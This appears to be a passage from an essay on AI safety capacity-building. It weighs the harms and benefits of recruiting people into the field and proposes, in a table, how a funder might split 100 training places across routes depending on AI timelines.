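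Critics argue that such founders are the problem, because concern about AI risk helped to inspire DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders answer that anyone who blames earlier recruiting for those companies should also credit it for the AI safety field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* accepts that recruiting can do harm, including by empowering the wrong people, but its best guess is that the benefits have been much larger. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe what would have happened without the recruiting. It's also hard to say which jobs count as safety work, since reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both more obedient and more useful.

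The risk is probably highest for experienced engineers, whose skills AI companies can use almost anywhere. Theorists who study idealised agents get fewer offers from these companies. Programmes could reduce the risk by favouring applicants who already have a specific safety job in mind, and by publishing where alumni work three years later, including those who didn't answer a survey.

### Dividing 100 places

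Suppose a funder can pay for 100 new training places in 2027. Each place could go to a beginner on a fellowship, a researcher learning to supervise, or an engineer learning about AI safety. In the table below, "soon" means transformative AI will probably arrive within about two years, and "late" means it's probably more than ten years away. The numbers are a judgement, and other reasonable people would differ by about ten places on some routes.

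Someone who expects advanced AI soon should give training places for conceptual research to people who already reason unusually well, such as experienced philosophers, because beginners won't be ready in time. Places for mathematical research should likewise go to experienced mathematicians, who could prepare clear definitions for AI to work from.

Someone who is unsure when AI will come should lean somewhat towards the quicker routes rather than simply average the other two columns. If AI comes soon, this may be the only round of training that matters, whereas if it comes late, there will be more rounds in which to add theorists. They should still train mentors now, because those mentors can train others in every later round. With 30 new mentors and managers, there would be two or three other newcomers for each, compared with 19 if there were only five.

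| Route | AI soon | AI late | Unsure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More standard fellowships | 10 | 10 | 10 | Graduates already far outnumber new jobs, so extra places should go only where a mentor has room for an exceptional applicant |
| Mentors and research managers | 25 | 35 | 30 | Managers help present fellows straight away, while mentors repay the cost over several years |
| Experienced engineers | 45 | 10 | 35 | They can improve security and monitoring within months, but AI may take over much of their work in the longer run |
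| Mathematicians and physicists | 10 | 20 | 10 | A few can state problems for AI to continue, and more could develop theory if they had ten years |
| Conceptual researchers | 10 | 25 | 15 | People will have to judge AI's research whenever it arrives, but most trainees need years to learn how |
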